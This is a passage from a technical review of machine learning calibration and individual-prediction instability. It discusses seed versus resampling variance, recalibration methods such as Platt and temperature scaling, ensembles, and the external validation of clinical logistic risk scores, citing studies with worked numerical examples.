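Spread can also come from the training program, since many programs use random numbers to choose the initial weights and the order of the training cases. A seed determines these numbers, so changing only the seed isolates the effect of the algorithm. Changing the data imitates recruiting new patients.

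Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared the two. They trained each type of classifier 100 times on different samples, then 100 times on the same sample with different seeds, and scored the same 10,000 test cases every time. They used two measures for each case:

- The interval width is the 97.5th percentile of its 100 scores minus the 2.5th percentile.
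- The decision flip rate is the fraction of pairs of learners that put the case on opposite sides of a decision threshold.

The flip rate is the rate at which pairs of learners disagree on a single case, so it is only about 0.5 even when 100 learners are evenly split. It differs from Riley and Collins's classification instability index, which is the fraction of refits that disagree with the original classifier. If the original classifier puts a patient above the threshold and 20% of refits put them below it, the index is 0.20, but the flip rate is about 0.32.

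In the simulation, labels followed a logistic model with five features, two of them useless. All the classifiers had similar accuracy, between 72.4% and 73.8% on average when trained on different samples of 500 cases. These are the interval widths for cases with true probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5:

| Classifier | Weights | New data, n = 500 | New seed, n = 500 | New data, n = 5,000 | New seed, n = 5,000 |
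|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 6 | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 6 | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression with polynomial features | 21 | 0.407 | 0 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 281 | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

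With 500 training cases, the two-layer network's scores varied over a range of 49 percentage points, almost twice as wide as for ordinary logistic regression. The network's extra flexibility didn't help here because the true model was logistic. Adding polynomial features to logistic regression widened the range almost as much, so a linear classifier isn't necessarily stable.

Logistic regression with a deterministic solver gave identical scores for every seed, as it must when training reaches the single minimum of a penalised loss. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of cases at each step, so the weights can keep jittering around the minimum. With 5,000 cases, this jitter alone gave a width of 0.105, nearly as large as the width from new data. In logistic regression, switching to a deterministic solver removes the jitter.

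Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed on neural networks as comparable to that of new data, but their results support this better for large samples than for small ones. With 5,000 cases, the two-layer network's width from new seeds was 60% of its width from new data, but with 500 cases it was only 28%. When data are scarce, retraining with different seeds is therefore a poor substitute for new data because it leaves out most of the spread.

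Decisions flipped mainly near the threshold, which was about 0.53. With new samples of 500 cases, the flip rate for cases with true probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5 was 0.30 for logistic regression with a deterministic solver and 0.40 for the two-layer network. For cases with true probabilities below 0.2, it was almost zero for both models, although their scores still varied a lot.

Miller and Blume repeated the experiment with the GUSTO-I patients, and again the network's scores varied more than those of logistic regression, whether they changed the data or the seed. High-risk patients had the widest intervals. The decision threshold was only about 0.07, so much of this variation didn't move patients across it. Miller and Blume judged the two classifiers equally good partly by accuracy, which means little here because predicting that everyone survives would be right 93% of the time. The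 similar logistic loss is better evidence that the classifiers are equally good.

### Equally accurate classifiers

If several classifiers do equally well on test data, choosing between them is partly arbitrary, and so are the scores that depend on the choice. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues studied this in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), using 1,500 neural networks for medical images. In their main experiment, they trained 50 networks for each combination of five image collections and four network designs. Each set of 50 started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer.

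In a conservative test, all but two of these networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. This doesn't show that they were equally good, since the breast ultrasound collection has only 156 test images and even large differences in accuracy could be due to chance. A more sensitive test, which compares two networks image by image, distinguished many more of them. For one network design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other networks remained indistinguishable from the best on the test images.

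The share of images that didn't get the same label from all 50 networks ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound. An image counted as unstable if even one network labeled it differently from the rest. Two networks picked at random gave different labels to only about 11% of the ultrasound images, close to their average error rate of 11.5%.

Agreement was much more misleading on chest X-rays. With the same network design, two randomly chosen networks disagreed on only about 3% of the predictions, but even the best of the 50 was wrong on 16%. The networks must have shared most of their errors, so finding them required labelled test images, and retraining with more seeds would not have helped. Bootstrapping also fails to reveal errors that every resampled dataset inherits, such as systematically wrong labels.

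The experiment also showed that bigger models aren't always less stable. Replacing a network of 5.3 million weights with one of 19.5 million raised the accuracy on breast ultrasound by 4.4 percentage points and the share of images with unanimous labels by 12.8 points. For blood cells, where the smaller network was already 99% accurate, hardly anything changed. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that extra capacity helps stability when it improves accuracy, but they looked only at labels, not scores.

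Scores can also depend on the choice of method. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five kinds of classifier on the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Unpenalised logistic regression, logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights, and a neural network all had an AUC of 0.84, but they gave one patient scores of 0.011, 0.028 and 0.012. Doctors often use a threshold of 0.02 for this diagnosis, so the penalty alone would have changed the decision.

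The penalised classifier put every patient above the threshold, which made it useless for ruling out a clot. Yusufujiang and colleagues had tuned the penalty by AUC, which does not detect when a penalty raises all the low scores. Retraining the same procedure on new patients might not have revealed the problem either, because a strong penalty tends to make scores more stable.

### Training against instability

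Instead of measuring the spread afterwards, one can try to reduce it during training. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, first train 200 neural networks on bootstrap samples. They then train one final network f on the original data, with a penalty for differing from the bootstrap networks f_b:

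training loss + (λ/n) · Σᵢ [average over b of |log f_b(xᵢ) − log f(xᵢ)|]

A larger λ pulls the final network's scores towards the middle of the bootstrap scores. Matijevic and Yau measured the average distance between a network's test scores and the median bootstrap score:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Network with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| GUSTO-I | 0.059 | 0.019 |
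| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill hospital patients) | 0.092 | 0.071 |

The AUC hardly changed. Averaging the bootstrap networks gave even more stable scores for about the same amount of computation. Matijevic and Yau prefer a single network because the networks in an average can rely on quite different features, which makes the average harder to interpret.

The measure is close to what the penalty minimises, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. It also doesn't measure the spread across learners, because a new set of patients would shift the bootstrap scores and their median, and the final network would change too. Showing that the method reduces this spread would require repeating the whole procedure on new samples and comparing the final networks.

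Another problem with the GUSTO-I result is that the ordinary network's scores differed significantly from the bootstrap median for 87% of patients. The rate should be roughly 5% if the ordinary network were one more draw from the same distribution as the bootstrap networks, and in the simulation it was 6%. The ordinary network on GUSTO-I seems to have differed systematically from the bootstrap networks, and the penalty may have mostly removed that difference.

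### Unstable scores and good decisions

A score that would change on retraining can still be worth using. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that someone who has to decide now should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain the estimate is. In their example, a statistician who has to catch a train can take either of two buses. If the data suggest a 70% chance of arriving on time with one and 67% with the other, the statistician should take the first, even though the difference is far from statistically significant. Uncertainty matters instead for deciding whether to collect more data. Vickers and colleagues discuss the average benefit of a classifier, but the argument applies equally to a single patient's score.

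The data of Pate and colleagues show that instability in individual scores can matter little for a population. They measured net benefit, which is the fraction of people who are true positives minus a weighted fraction who are false positives. At a treatment threshold of 10%, each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. For women, the model trained on the whole population had a net benefit of 0.022. Models trained on only 1,434 women had a median net benefit of 0.020, and 95% of them were between 0.017 and 0.021. The median model kept about nine tenths of the benefit, although individual scores near the threshold often varied by 14 percentage points.

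This is because the patients whose treatment changes most easily are those near the threshold, where the decision matters least. With these weights, treating a person with true probability r adds r − (1 − r)/9 to the total. This is 0.011 for someone at 11% and 0.222 for someone at 30%, so overlooking the second person loses twenty times as much. A wide interval can also be harmless if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of an interval from 0.3 to 0.95, which may not matter if the whole range counts as high risk.

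This is a good defence of using an imperfect risk score for a screening programme, but a weaker one for a patient who wants to know their own risk. It also doesn't guarantee that errors are similar across groups. In one of Riley and Collins's classifiers, the mean absolute difference was 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men. They considered that gap small, but the difference could be much larger for groups with few patients in the training data.

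Riley and colleagues (2025) accept that a best estimate should guide the decision, but recommend that developers still quantify the uncertainty, though not always for the patient, who may find a range around a probability confusing or frightening. A regulator or doctor needs to know whether a score of 0.24 could as easily have been 0.58.

They add that the uncertainty can change the best estimate. In their example, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. Logistic regression gives him 0.051, but the mean of his bootstrap scores is 0.047, so they advise against the biopsy. The principle is sound, since the Bayes-optimal probability is also an average over plausible weights, but the example is doubtful. The logistic curve is convex at low scores, so averaging over errors in the weights should by itself raise his score. It fell because most refits scored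 him lower than the original classifier, with a median of 0.043. Each refit uses fewer distinct patients, which tends to inflate the weights and push low scores lower. If that happened here, the original score was probably already too low, and averaging lowered it further.

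## Experiments that try to correct the score

If a classifier seems overconfident, its scores can be recalibrated without retraining it. Recalibration involves scoring some labelled cases that weren't used in training, checking how often the predictions at each score were right, and adjusting later scores to match. The cases must be new to the classifier because it looks more reliable on its training set than on new cases.

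### Fitting a function to held-out scores

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for another kind of linear classifier, replaces the pre-activation z with a straight-line function of z:

corrected score = σ(Az + B)

A and B are the numbers that give the lowest logistic loss on the held-out cases. Platt scaling is therefore a second logistic regression, whose only feature is the first classifier's pre-activation. It has just two weights to fit, so the textbook theory applies to it with a few hundred held-out cases, however many weights the first classifier has. If the fit gives A = 0.5 and B = −0.2, for example, the scores change like this:

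| Original score | z | 0.5z − 0.2 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.197 | −1.299 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.899 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 2.098 | 0.89 |

An A below 1 makes scores less extreme. B moves them all in the same direction, which corrects a classifier that predicts too many or too few positives overall.

Temperature scaling is the special case with B = 0, and its only parameter is the temperature T = 1/A. With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a score of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1). For a linear classifier without an intercept, temperature scaling is the same as dividing every weight by T. The predicted labels don't change, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

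Isotonic regression requires only that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one, and it assumes no formula for the curve. Suppose five held-out cases with scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the usual algorithm pools these two cases and gives both the average of their labels. The corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. As *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes, the method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits more easily. In this example, it raises a score of 0.80 to 1, which means certainty, on the evidence of only two cases.

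Platt's straight line is exactly right if the pre-activations z of positive and negative cases are both normally distributed with the same variance v. The log odds are then the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities, plus a constant. The z² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line with slope (μ₁ − μ₀)/v, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means for positive and negative cases. If the variances differ, a z² term remains, and the correction has three numbers to fit instead of two. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) includes this version, called quadratic scaling, in a comparison of dozens of corrections on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and classifier.

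For two-class problems, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration (another logistic formula with three parameters) did best on average. For image networks, more than 80% of the corrections did better than the uncorrected scores. For classical methods on tabular data, including logistic regression, about half did worse than the uncorrected scores, and no correction improved on them consistently.

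In that benchmark, Berta and colleagues' implementation of scikit-learn's version of Platt scaling used the score s instead of z, and it made the classical classifiers worse. One reason is that no choice of A and B makes σ(As + B) equal s for every s, so this version distorts even a perfectly calibrated classifier. Corrections that sort scores into bins did well on ECE but worsened the Brier score. Binned ECE favours methods that use bins and doesn't measure the information they discard.

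Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, found less benefit from Platt scaling. Across 21 kinds of classifier, it lowered the logistic loss in only 49.8% of instances, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration. Isotonic regression slightly raised the loss on average, as one might expect from a method that can output 0 and 1. But they took the held-out cases from the training data, so each corrected classifier had learned from fewer cases than the uncorrected one. They acknowledge that their results can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the smaller training set. For a classifier that is already good, the held-out cases may be more useful as training data.

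### Choosing the temperature by the average

In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) replace the lowest-loss condition for choosing T with a simpler one: the average confidence on the held-out cases, where confidence is the larger of s and 1 − s, must equal the accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident on average but right only 80% of the time, they raise T until the average confidence is 80%. The Bayes-optimal probability meets this condition without any correction.

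The two methods are closely related. For each held-out case, define the error as the corrected confidence minus 1 if the label was right, and as the corrected confidence itself if it was wrong. Expectation consistency makes the average error zero. Setting the slope of the logistic loss to zero shows that temperature scaling does the same for a weighted average, with each case weighted by its distance from the boundary, |z|. If some temperature calibrates the classifier at every level, both methods find it, given enough held-out cases. Otherwise, temperature scaling gives more weight to the extreme scores.

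On real images, the two methods performed almost equally well. For eight combinations of network and image collection, the ECE after expectation consistency was at most half a percentage point lower than after temperature scaling, and never higher. One network's ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with temperature scaling and to 4.8% with expectation consistency.

Clarté and colleagues also calculated both temperatures exactly for penalised logistic regression with normal features. When the labels followed a logistic curve, the ECEs differed by about 0.01 percentage points. When the true probability was a step function with values 0, ½ and 1, the temperatures differed by about 30% at 20 cases per weight, and expectation consistency had the lower ECE. This result is a modest argument for expectation consistency, because its criterion is closer to ECE than the loss is, and few real problems have true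 probabilities that follow a step function.

### Correcting for the angle

All these methods learn the correction from held-out labels. With normal features one can instead calculate it, because the calibration gap depends only on the norm of ŵ and its angle θ to the true weights w\*. Li and Sur do this in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025). Their "angular" score is

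E[σ\*(cos θ · z/‖ŵ‖ + sin θ · Z)]

where Z is a standard normal random number and E the average over it. The function σ\* is the true curve, with its steepness adjusted so that the true pre-activation has variance 1. (If the features are correlated, ‖ŵ‖ stands for the standard deviation of the fitted pre-activation.)

This average is the frequency of positives from the earlier gap formula, with pre-activations measured in units of ‖w\*‖. The score is calibrated because each case gets the frequency of positives among cases with the same z. For the earlier invented classifier with ‖w\*‖ = 2, ‖ŵ‖ = 3 and cos θ = 0.8, the correction lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.71.

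As the angle grows, noise replaces more of the classifier's signal. At 0 degrees there is no noise, and at 90 degrees every input gets the overall frequency of positives as its score.

If θ is known exactly, the score is calibrated for any number of cases and weights. If θ is estimated, the calibration gap goes to zero as n and d grow together, as long as the estimate converges to the true angle.

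The angular score is also the best function of z. Suppose that half the cases with some value of z have a true probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.9. A function of z must give them all the same number, and the mean, 0.75, has the lowest mean squared distance from the true probabilities, 0.0225. Any other number increases this error by the square of its distance from 0.75. Li and Sur prove that the same choice is best for every Bregman divergence, a family of distance measures that includes squared error and the expected excess in logistic loss.

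Platt scaling approaches this optimum as the number of held-out labels grows, if the true curve and the curve that Platt scaling fits are both probit curves. Averaging a probit curve over normal noise gives a flatter probit curve, which a straight-line change in z can reproduce. This is nearly true of logistic curves too, because they are close to probit curves. In the invented example, Platt scaling with A = 0.42 and B = 0 turns scores of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 into 0.54, 0.72 and 0.87, which are close to the angular scores of 0.54, 0.71 and 0.88. So the right temperature can make up for nearly all of the angle's effect on calibration, although it can't improve the angle itself.

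The angular method needs few labels, but it assumes that the true curve, including its steepness, is known. It also needs the covariances between the features, which one can estimate from unlabelled cases. A formula applied to the training data gives the size of cos θ, and some held-out labels determine its sign. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 2,000 weights, the formula estimated the covariance between the true and fitted pre-activations as 0.436, close to the actual 0.453. The angular score was well calibrated, but Platt scaling with 100 held-out labels was not.

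Li and Sur then replaced the simulated features with real ones. The first three rows of this table use features from pretrained networks, and the columns give the ECE:

| Source of the features | Uncorrected | Angular | Platt, 100 labels | Platt, 500 labels | Isotonic, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
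| Tox21 (molecules) | 0.139 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.170 | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| Gene sequences | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.088 |

The angular score had the lowest ECE on 15 of 20 further datasets. Its average ECE was 0.026, compared with 0.049 for Platt scaling with 100 labels and 0.034 with 500. Its worst failure was on smartphone movement data, where it had an ECE of 0.094 and isotonic regression with 500 labels had 0.033.

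These results are less practical than they look. The formula for the angle was unstable on the real features, so Li and Sur drew true weights at random, simulated the labels from them, and gave the method the true angle, which would be unknown with real labels. The experiment does support the claim that the correction still works when the features aren't normally distributed, provided the angle and the curve are known.

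The uncorrected column may also exaggerate the problem. The classifiers had no intercept, but the labels followed σ(3u + 1), which makes about 62% of them positive if u is standard normal. Without an intercept, logistic scores average about 0.5 when the features are centred, and that mismatch alone produces an ECE of about 0.12. The comparison with Platt scaling is more informative. With a few hundred labels, Platt scaling recovered most of the advantage on most datasets without knowledge of w\*.

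### Averaging several learners

Averaging the scores of several learners changes their calibration too, and not always for the better. The two learners in the invented population of groups A, B and C were both perfectly calibrated:

| Group | True probability | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

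The average of the two learners' scores is not calibrated. Of the people it scores at 0.7, 90% are positive, and of those it scores at 0.5, only 10% are. Its Brier score is still 0.17, better than the 0.197 of each learner, because it separates group B from the other two groups, which neither learner does. Recalibrating the average, so that 0.7 becomes 0.9 and 0.5 becomes 0.1, would give everyone their true probability.

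Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved that averaging always pushes scores toward underconfidence. They measure overconfidence by the Brier score minus the average of s(1 − s), which is the Brier score one would expect if the scores were right. The difference is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. When two learners' scores are averaged, the result for the combined classifier is the mean of their two values minus half the mean squared difference between their scores, so it becomes less confident the more the learners disagree. In the example, the mean is 0 and the combined classifier's value is −0.053.

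This helps when the learners are overconfident. In the earlier example of learners with different random features, about 80% of the cases that one learner scored at 0.90 were positive. The same formulas give 85% for the average of three learners' pre-activations and 89% for the average of infinitely many.

Rahaman and Thiery showed both effects with neural networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories:

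| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 0.411 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.308 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Average of the corrected networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.331 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.303 |

Most early experiments compared only the first two rows, which explains the common belief that averaging by itself improves calibration. Averaging helped there because the single networks were overconfident. When each network was already nearly calibrated, averaging made the ECE six times as large.

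*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) later reached the same conclusion from theory and from experiments with its own networks on CIFAR-100. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), networks that forecast El Niño were well calibrated individually but underconfident when averaged, and fitting a temperature after averaging corrected this. The order of the two steps matters more than the choice between them, because averaging makes the score more informative and recalibration then corrects its scale.

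Correcting before averaging seems to work better when the images come from a different source than the training images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, averaged groups of three networks on eight tasks. Correcting after averaging gave the lower ECE on most tasks for images like the training images, but correcting before averaging was consistently better for images from other hospitals, scanners or places. A plausible reason is that networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar images, and the underconfidence from averaging calibrated networks offsets this.

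For ordinary logistic regression, averaging changes nothing unless the learners were trained on different cases or features.

### Two cases with the same score

Every correction of a single learner's score gives two people with the same score the same corrected score, however different their true probabilities are. More held-out data can't remove this limit.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a classifier can be calibrated and have the best possible accuracy while all of its scores are wrong. Suppose it outputs 0.7 for a group in which half the people have a true probability of 0.6 and half 0.8, and 0.2 for a group split evenly between 0.1 and 0.3. It picks the more likely label for everyone, and each score matches the average frequency in its group, but each person's score is off by 0.1. Recalibration would not change the scores, because they are already calibrated.

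Recalibration can reduce the Brier score's calibration loss but never its grouping loss, which measures this variation. A strictly increasing function, such as Platt scaling with a positive A, leaves the grouping loss unchanged. Isotonic regression and binning can increase it because they map some different scores to the same corrected score. Reducing the grouping loss requires information that the score doesn't contain, such as another feature or a second learner. This is why averaging the two learners could help groups A, B and C when correcting either one alone would not have.

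### When the new cases are different

Recalibration can also fail when the population changes, because people with the same score can have different true probabilities. Suppose the classifier above is used in a population where three quarters of the people who score 0.7 have a true probability of 0.6, instead of half. Now only 65% of them are positive, so the classifier is overconfident, even though only the mixture of people has changed and nobody's true probability has. If everyone with a score of 0.7 had a true probability of 0.7, a change in the mixture would not affect calibration at that score. More generally, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named temperature method above, shows that calibration carries over if the average true probability at each score is the same in both populations.

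Refitting the correction on the old held-out cases with new weights can sometimes repair it without new labels. In this example, counting each person of the first kind 1.5 times and each of the second kind 0.5 times gives the required 65%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists two requirements for this reweighting: the probability of a label given the features must not change, and every kind of new case must also occur among the held-out cases.

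Scores need a different adjustment if the frequency of positives changes but positive and negative cases each look the same as before. All the odds then change by the same factor. If a disease affected half the held-out patients but affects only a tenth of the new ones, the odds fall by a factor of 9, and a calibrated 0.90 should become 0.50.

Without such adjustments, a correction can be useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature to clear satellite images and applied it to images with heavy cloud. The ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), corrections that worked well on clean photographs even made some networks' calibration worse on severely degraded ones. This could happen if a network is underconfident on clean images. The correction then raises its confidence, which is the wrong direction for images on which it makes many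 more mistakes.

Roschewitz and colleagues found a crude remedy for single networks. They added photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the categories, to the held-out images, about one for every ten. Temperature scaling on this mixture improved calibration on unfamiliar images for all eight tasks, even though the textures were unrelated to mammograms or chest X-rays. On several tasks it also worsened calibration on familiar images. A correction that is right for one population is generally wrong for another, and researchers can't reliably tell by how much without labels from the new population.

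## Clinical risk scores tested on new patients

Medicine has the longest record of comparing logistic scores with people's later outcomes. In an external validation, researchers apply a finished classifier, with its weights unchanged, to patients from another hospital, country or period. The results can differ considerably from those in the original publication.

### The calibration intercept and slope

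A reliability diagram needs a lot of patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers, mention a suggested minimum of 200 with the disease and 200 without. For smaller samples they recommend two numbers that go back to the statistician David Cox, who proposed in 1958 to regress the observed outcomes on the pre-activation z:

log odds of a positive label = a + b · z

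Here a is the calibration intercept and b the calibration slope. If the scores are right, a is 0 and b is 1. Platt scaling fits the same equation but uses it to correct the scores rather than to assess them.

A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.63, for example, about 80% of the patients scored 0.90 are positive, as are about 20% of those scored 0.10. A slope above 1 means that the scores are not extreme enough. Researchers often estimate the intercept a with b held at 1, so that it measures only whether the predicted risks are too high or too low on average. A negative intercept then means that they are too high.

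An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee calibration, because the true curve may bend in a way that a straight line misses. Van Calster and colleagues call meeting these two conditions "weak" calibration. Their "moderate" calibration is calibration as defined earlier. Their "strong" calibration, which they consider utopian, requires the score to match the frequency for every combination of features.

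An unpenalised logistic regression has a calibration slope of exactly 1 on its training set, because its weights already minimise the loss there and rescaling them cannot lower it.

### Overfitting and shrinkage

When the features are normally distributed, the inflated norm and the wrong direction of the fitted weights both lower the slope. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the slope for simulations by regressing the true pre-activation, instead of the outcomes, on the fitted one. The earlier norm-and-angle formula gives this slope as (‖w\*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ, which is 0.53 for the invented classifier with norms of 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8.

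The obvious remedy is to multiply all the weights by a number below 1, called a shrinkage factor, and then refit the intercept. The usual estimate of the right factor needs no new patients:

shrinkage factor ≈ 1 − d/Δχ²

Δχ² is twice the amount by which the features lower the total training loss compared with an intercept-only model. A useless feature still lowers the loss a little by chance, and d useless features produce a Δχ² of about d, so d/Δχ² is roughly the share of the apparent fit due to chance. If 20 weights give a Δχ² of 200, the factor is 1 − 20/200 = 0.9, and a score of 0.90 becomes about 0.88.

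Current sample-size rules for medical risk scores turn this around and choose n so that the expected slope is close to 1, usually 0.9. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, give the formula, which Riley and others derived in 2019:

n = d / [(S − 1) · log(1 − R²/S)]

S is the target slope and R² is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much the features improve the fit. Two other criteria, for the optimism in R² and the precision of the average risk, can raise n further. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* applies the rule to a score with 118 weights for pregnancy complications, which affect 7.6% of deliveries. The researchers needed 12,196 deliveries. That is 103 deliveries per weight, but only 7.9 deliveries with complications per weight, fewer than the ten that an older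 rule of thumb required.

The formula has the same rate as the exact theory. Δχ² grows in proportion to n, so the expected shortfall of the slope from 1 is proportional to d/n, like the calibration gap that Bai and colleagues derived. The constants differ, though. For normal features and equally common labels, they work out as follows:

| ‖w\*‖ | AUC with the true weights | Shortfall by the shrinkage approximation | Shortfall by the exact theory, small d/n |
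|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 5.3 d/n | 5.9 d/n |
| √5 | 0.88 | 1.9 d/n | 2.7 d/n |

So the approximation is slightly optimistic when the signal is weak and becomes badly so when it is strong. Simulations by Pavlou and colleagues agree with this. They found that for the slope to reach its target, the recommended n may have to rise by 20% at an AUC of 0.80, by 50% at 0.85 and by 100% at 0.90. They attribute the error to an assumption that σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) varies little between patients, which fails when many scores are near 0 or 1. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with ten features. When AUCs were high, the data at the recommended n were often nearly separable and the classifiers gave extreme scores.

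Even for a modest signal (‖w\*‖ = 1), the rule requires about 48 cases per weight, far more than the textbook's five or ten.

The recommended sample size controls only the average slope over many hypothetical training sets. Pavlou and colleagues simulated scores with an AUC of 0.70 for a disease that affects 10% of patients, using enough training cases for an average slope of 0.9. With 12 features, 73% of the classifiers had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. With four features, only 54% did, because the recommended n is smaller and chance has more effect on the slope, as in the theory for finite n. Raising the four-feature share to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients.

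A single shrinkage factor must also be estimated from the same small dataset as the weights. Van Calster and colleagues warn that penalties can't be relied on to solve the problem of small samples either, and they say it can be reasonable not to develop a model at all.

### Three causes of failure

More training data reduces overfitting, but a score can still fail on new patients if the disease is more or less common among them than in the training data (a different base rate), or if the features are related to the disease differently.

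Suppose a hospital has a blood test that is positive in half its patients. Its classifier outputs 0.50 for them and 0.10 for the rest, so the average score is 0.30. Consider three hospitals where this classifier goes wrong:

- In the first, the weight on the blood test was too large because of overfitting. The actual frequencies are 0.45 and 0.15.
- In the second, the disease is less common, affecting 12.5% of patients instead of 30%, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. All the odds are a third of what they were.
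- In the third, the laboratory uses a less reliable version of the test. A positive result used to multiply the odds of disease by 9, and now it multiplies them by only 3.

The simplest repair is to shift the intercept until the average score matches the overall frequency. This is what happens:

| Cause | Slope | Frequencies at scores 0.10 and 0.50 | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 0.70 | 0.15 and 0.45 | 0.10 and 0.50 |
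| Lower base rate | 1 | 0.036 and 0.25 | 0.036 and 0.25 |
| Changed relation | 0.50 | 0.10 and 0.25 | 0.046 and 0.30 |

The shift fully corrects the second hospital's scores. It doesn't change the first hospital's scores, because their average was already right. At the third hospital it introduces an error, lowering the score of patients with a negative test from 0.10, which was correct, to below 0.05.

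Refitting the slope as well would correct all three, but only because this classifier has a single feature. If a classifier had ten features and only one had changed, patients with the same original score could now have different risks. Correcting that would require refitting the individual weights, which takes many more new patients.

A classifier does not need recalibrating for a different base rate if its features explain the difference. A hospital with older patients will see more heart disease, but a classifier that weights age correctly will already give those patients higher scores.

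### Scores in new hospitals

Versions of EuroSCORE, a logistic score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, have overestimated the average risk in one test and underestimated it in another. *Clinical performances of the EuroSCORE II* tested two versions at a single centre. The old logistic version predicted that 6.60% of patients would die, and 3.65% did. Its successor, EuroSCORE II, was much closer, at 3.51%. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* tested EuroSCORE II at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level, where it predicted that 2.9% of bypass patients would die, and 6.1% did. For surgery on the thoracic aorta, there were 4.67 times as many deaths as predicted, though only ten patients died. If the ratio of actual to predicted deaths really differs between operations, changing the model's intercept can't correct the predictions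 for all of them, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a logistic model for narrowed coronary arteries in patients with chest pain. Researchers trained it on 5,677 patients in Europe and America, 31% of whom had the disease, and others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The scores in Innsbruck were much too high, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, even though the higher base rate alone should have made them too low. They were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation with a training set of that size, because the shrinkage approximation gives a slope of 0.97 even with 20 weights and an R² of only 0.1. Most of the failure probably came from features that meant something different in Innsbruck, or that doctors there measured differently.

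A low slope alone is therefore not evidence of overfitting, although researchers often treat it as such. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37 for four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries and calls them consistent with overfitting. But for the model with the best average slope, the predicted range of slopes in a new country was 0.45 to 1.25. The model's weights were the same everywhere, so overfitting can't easily explain such large differences between countries.

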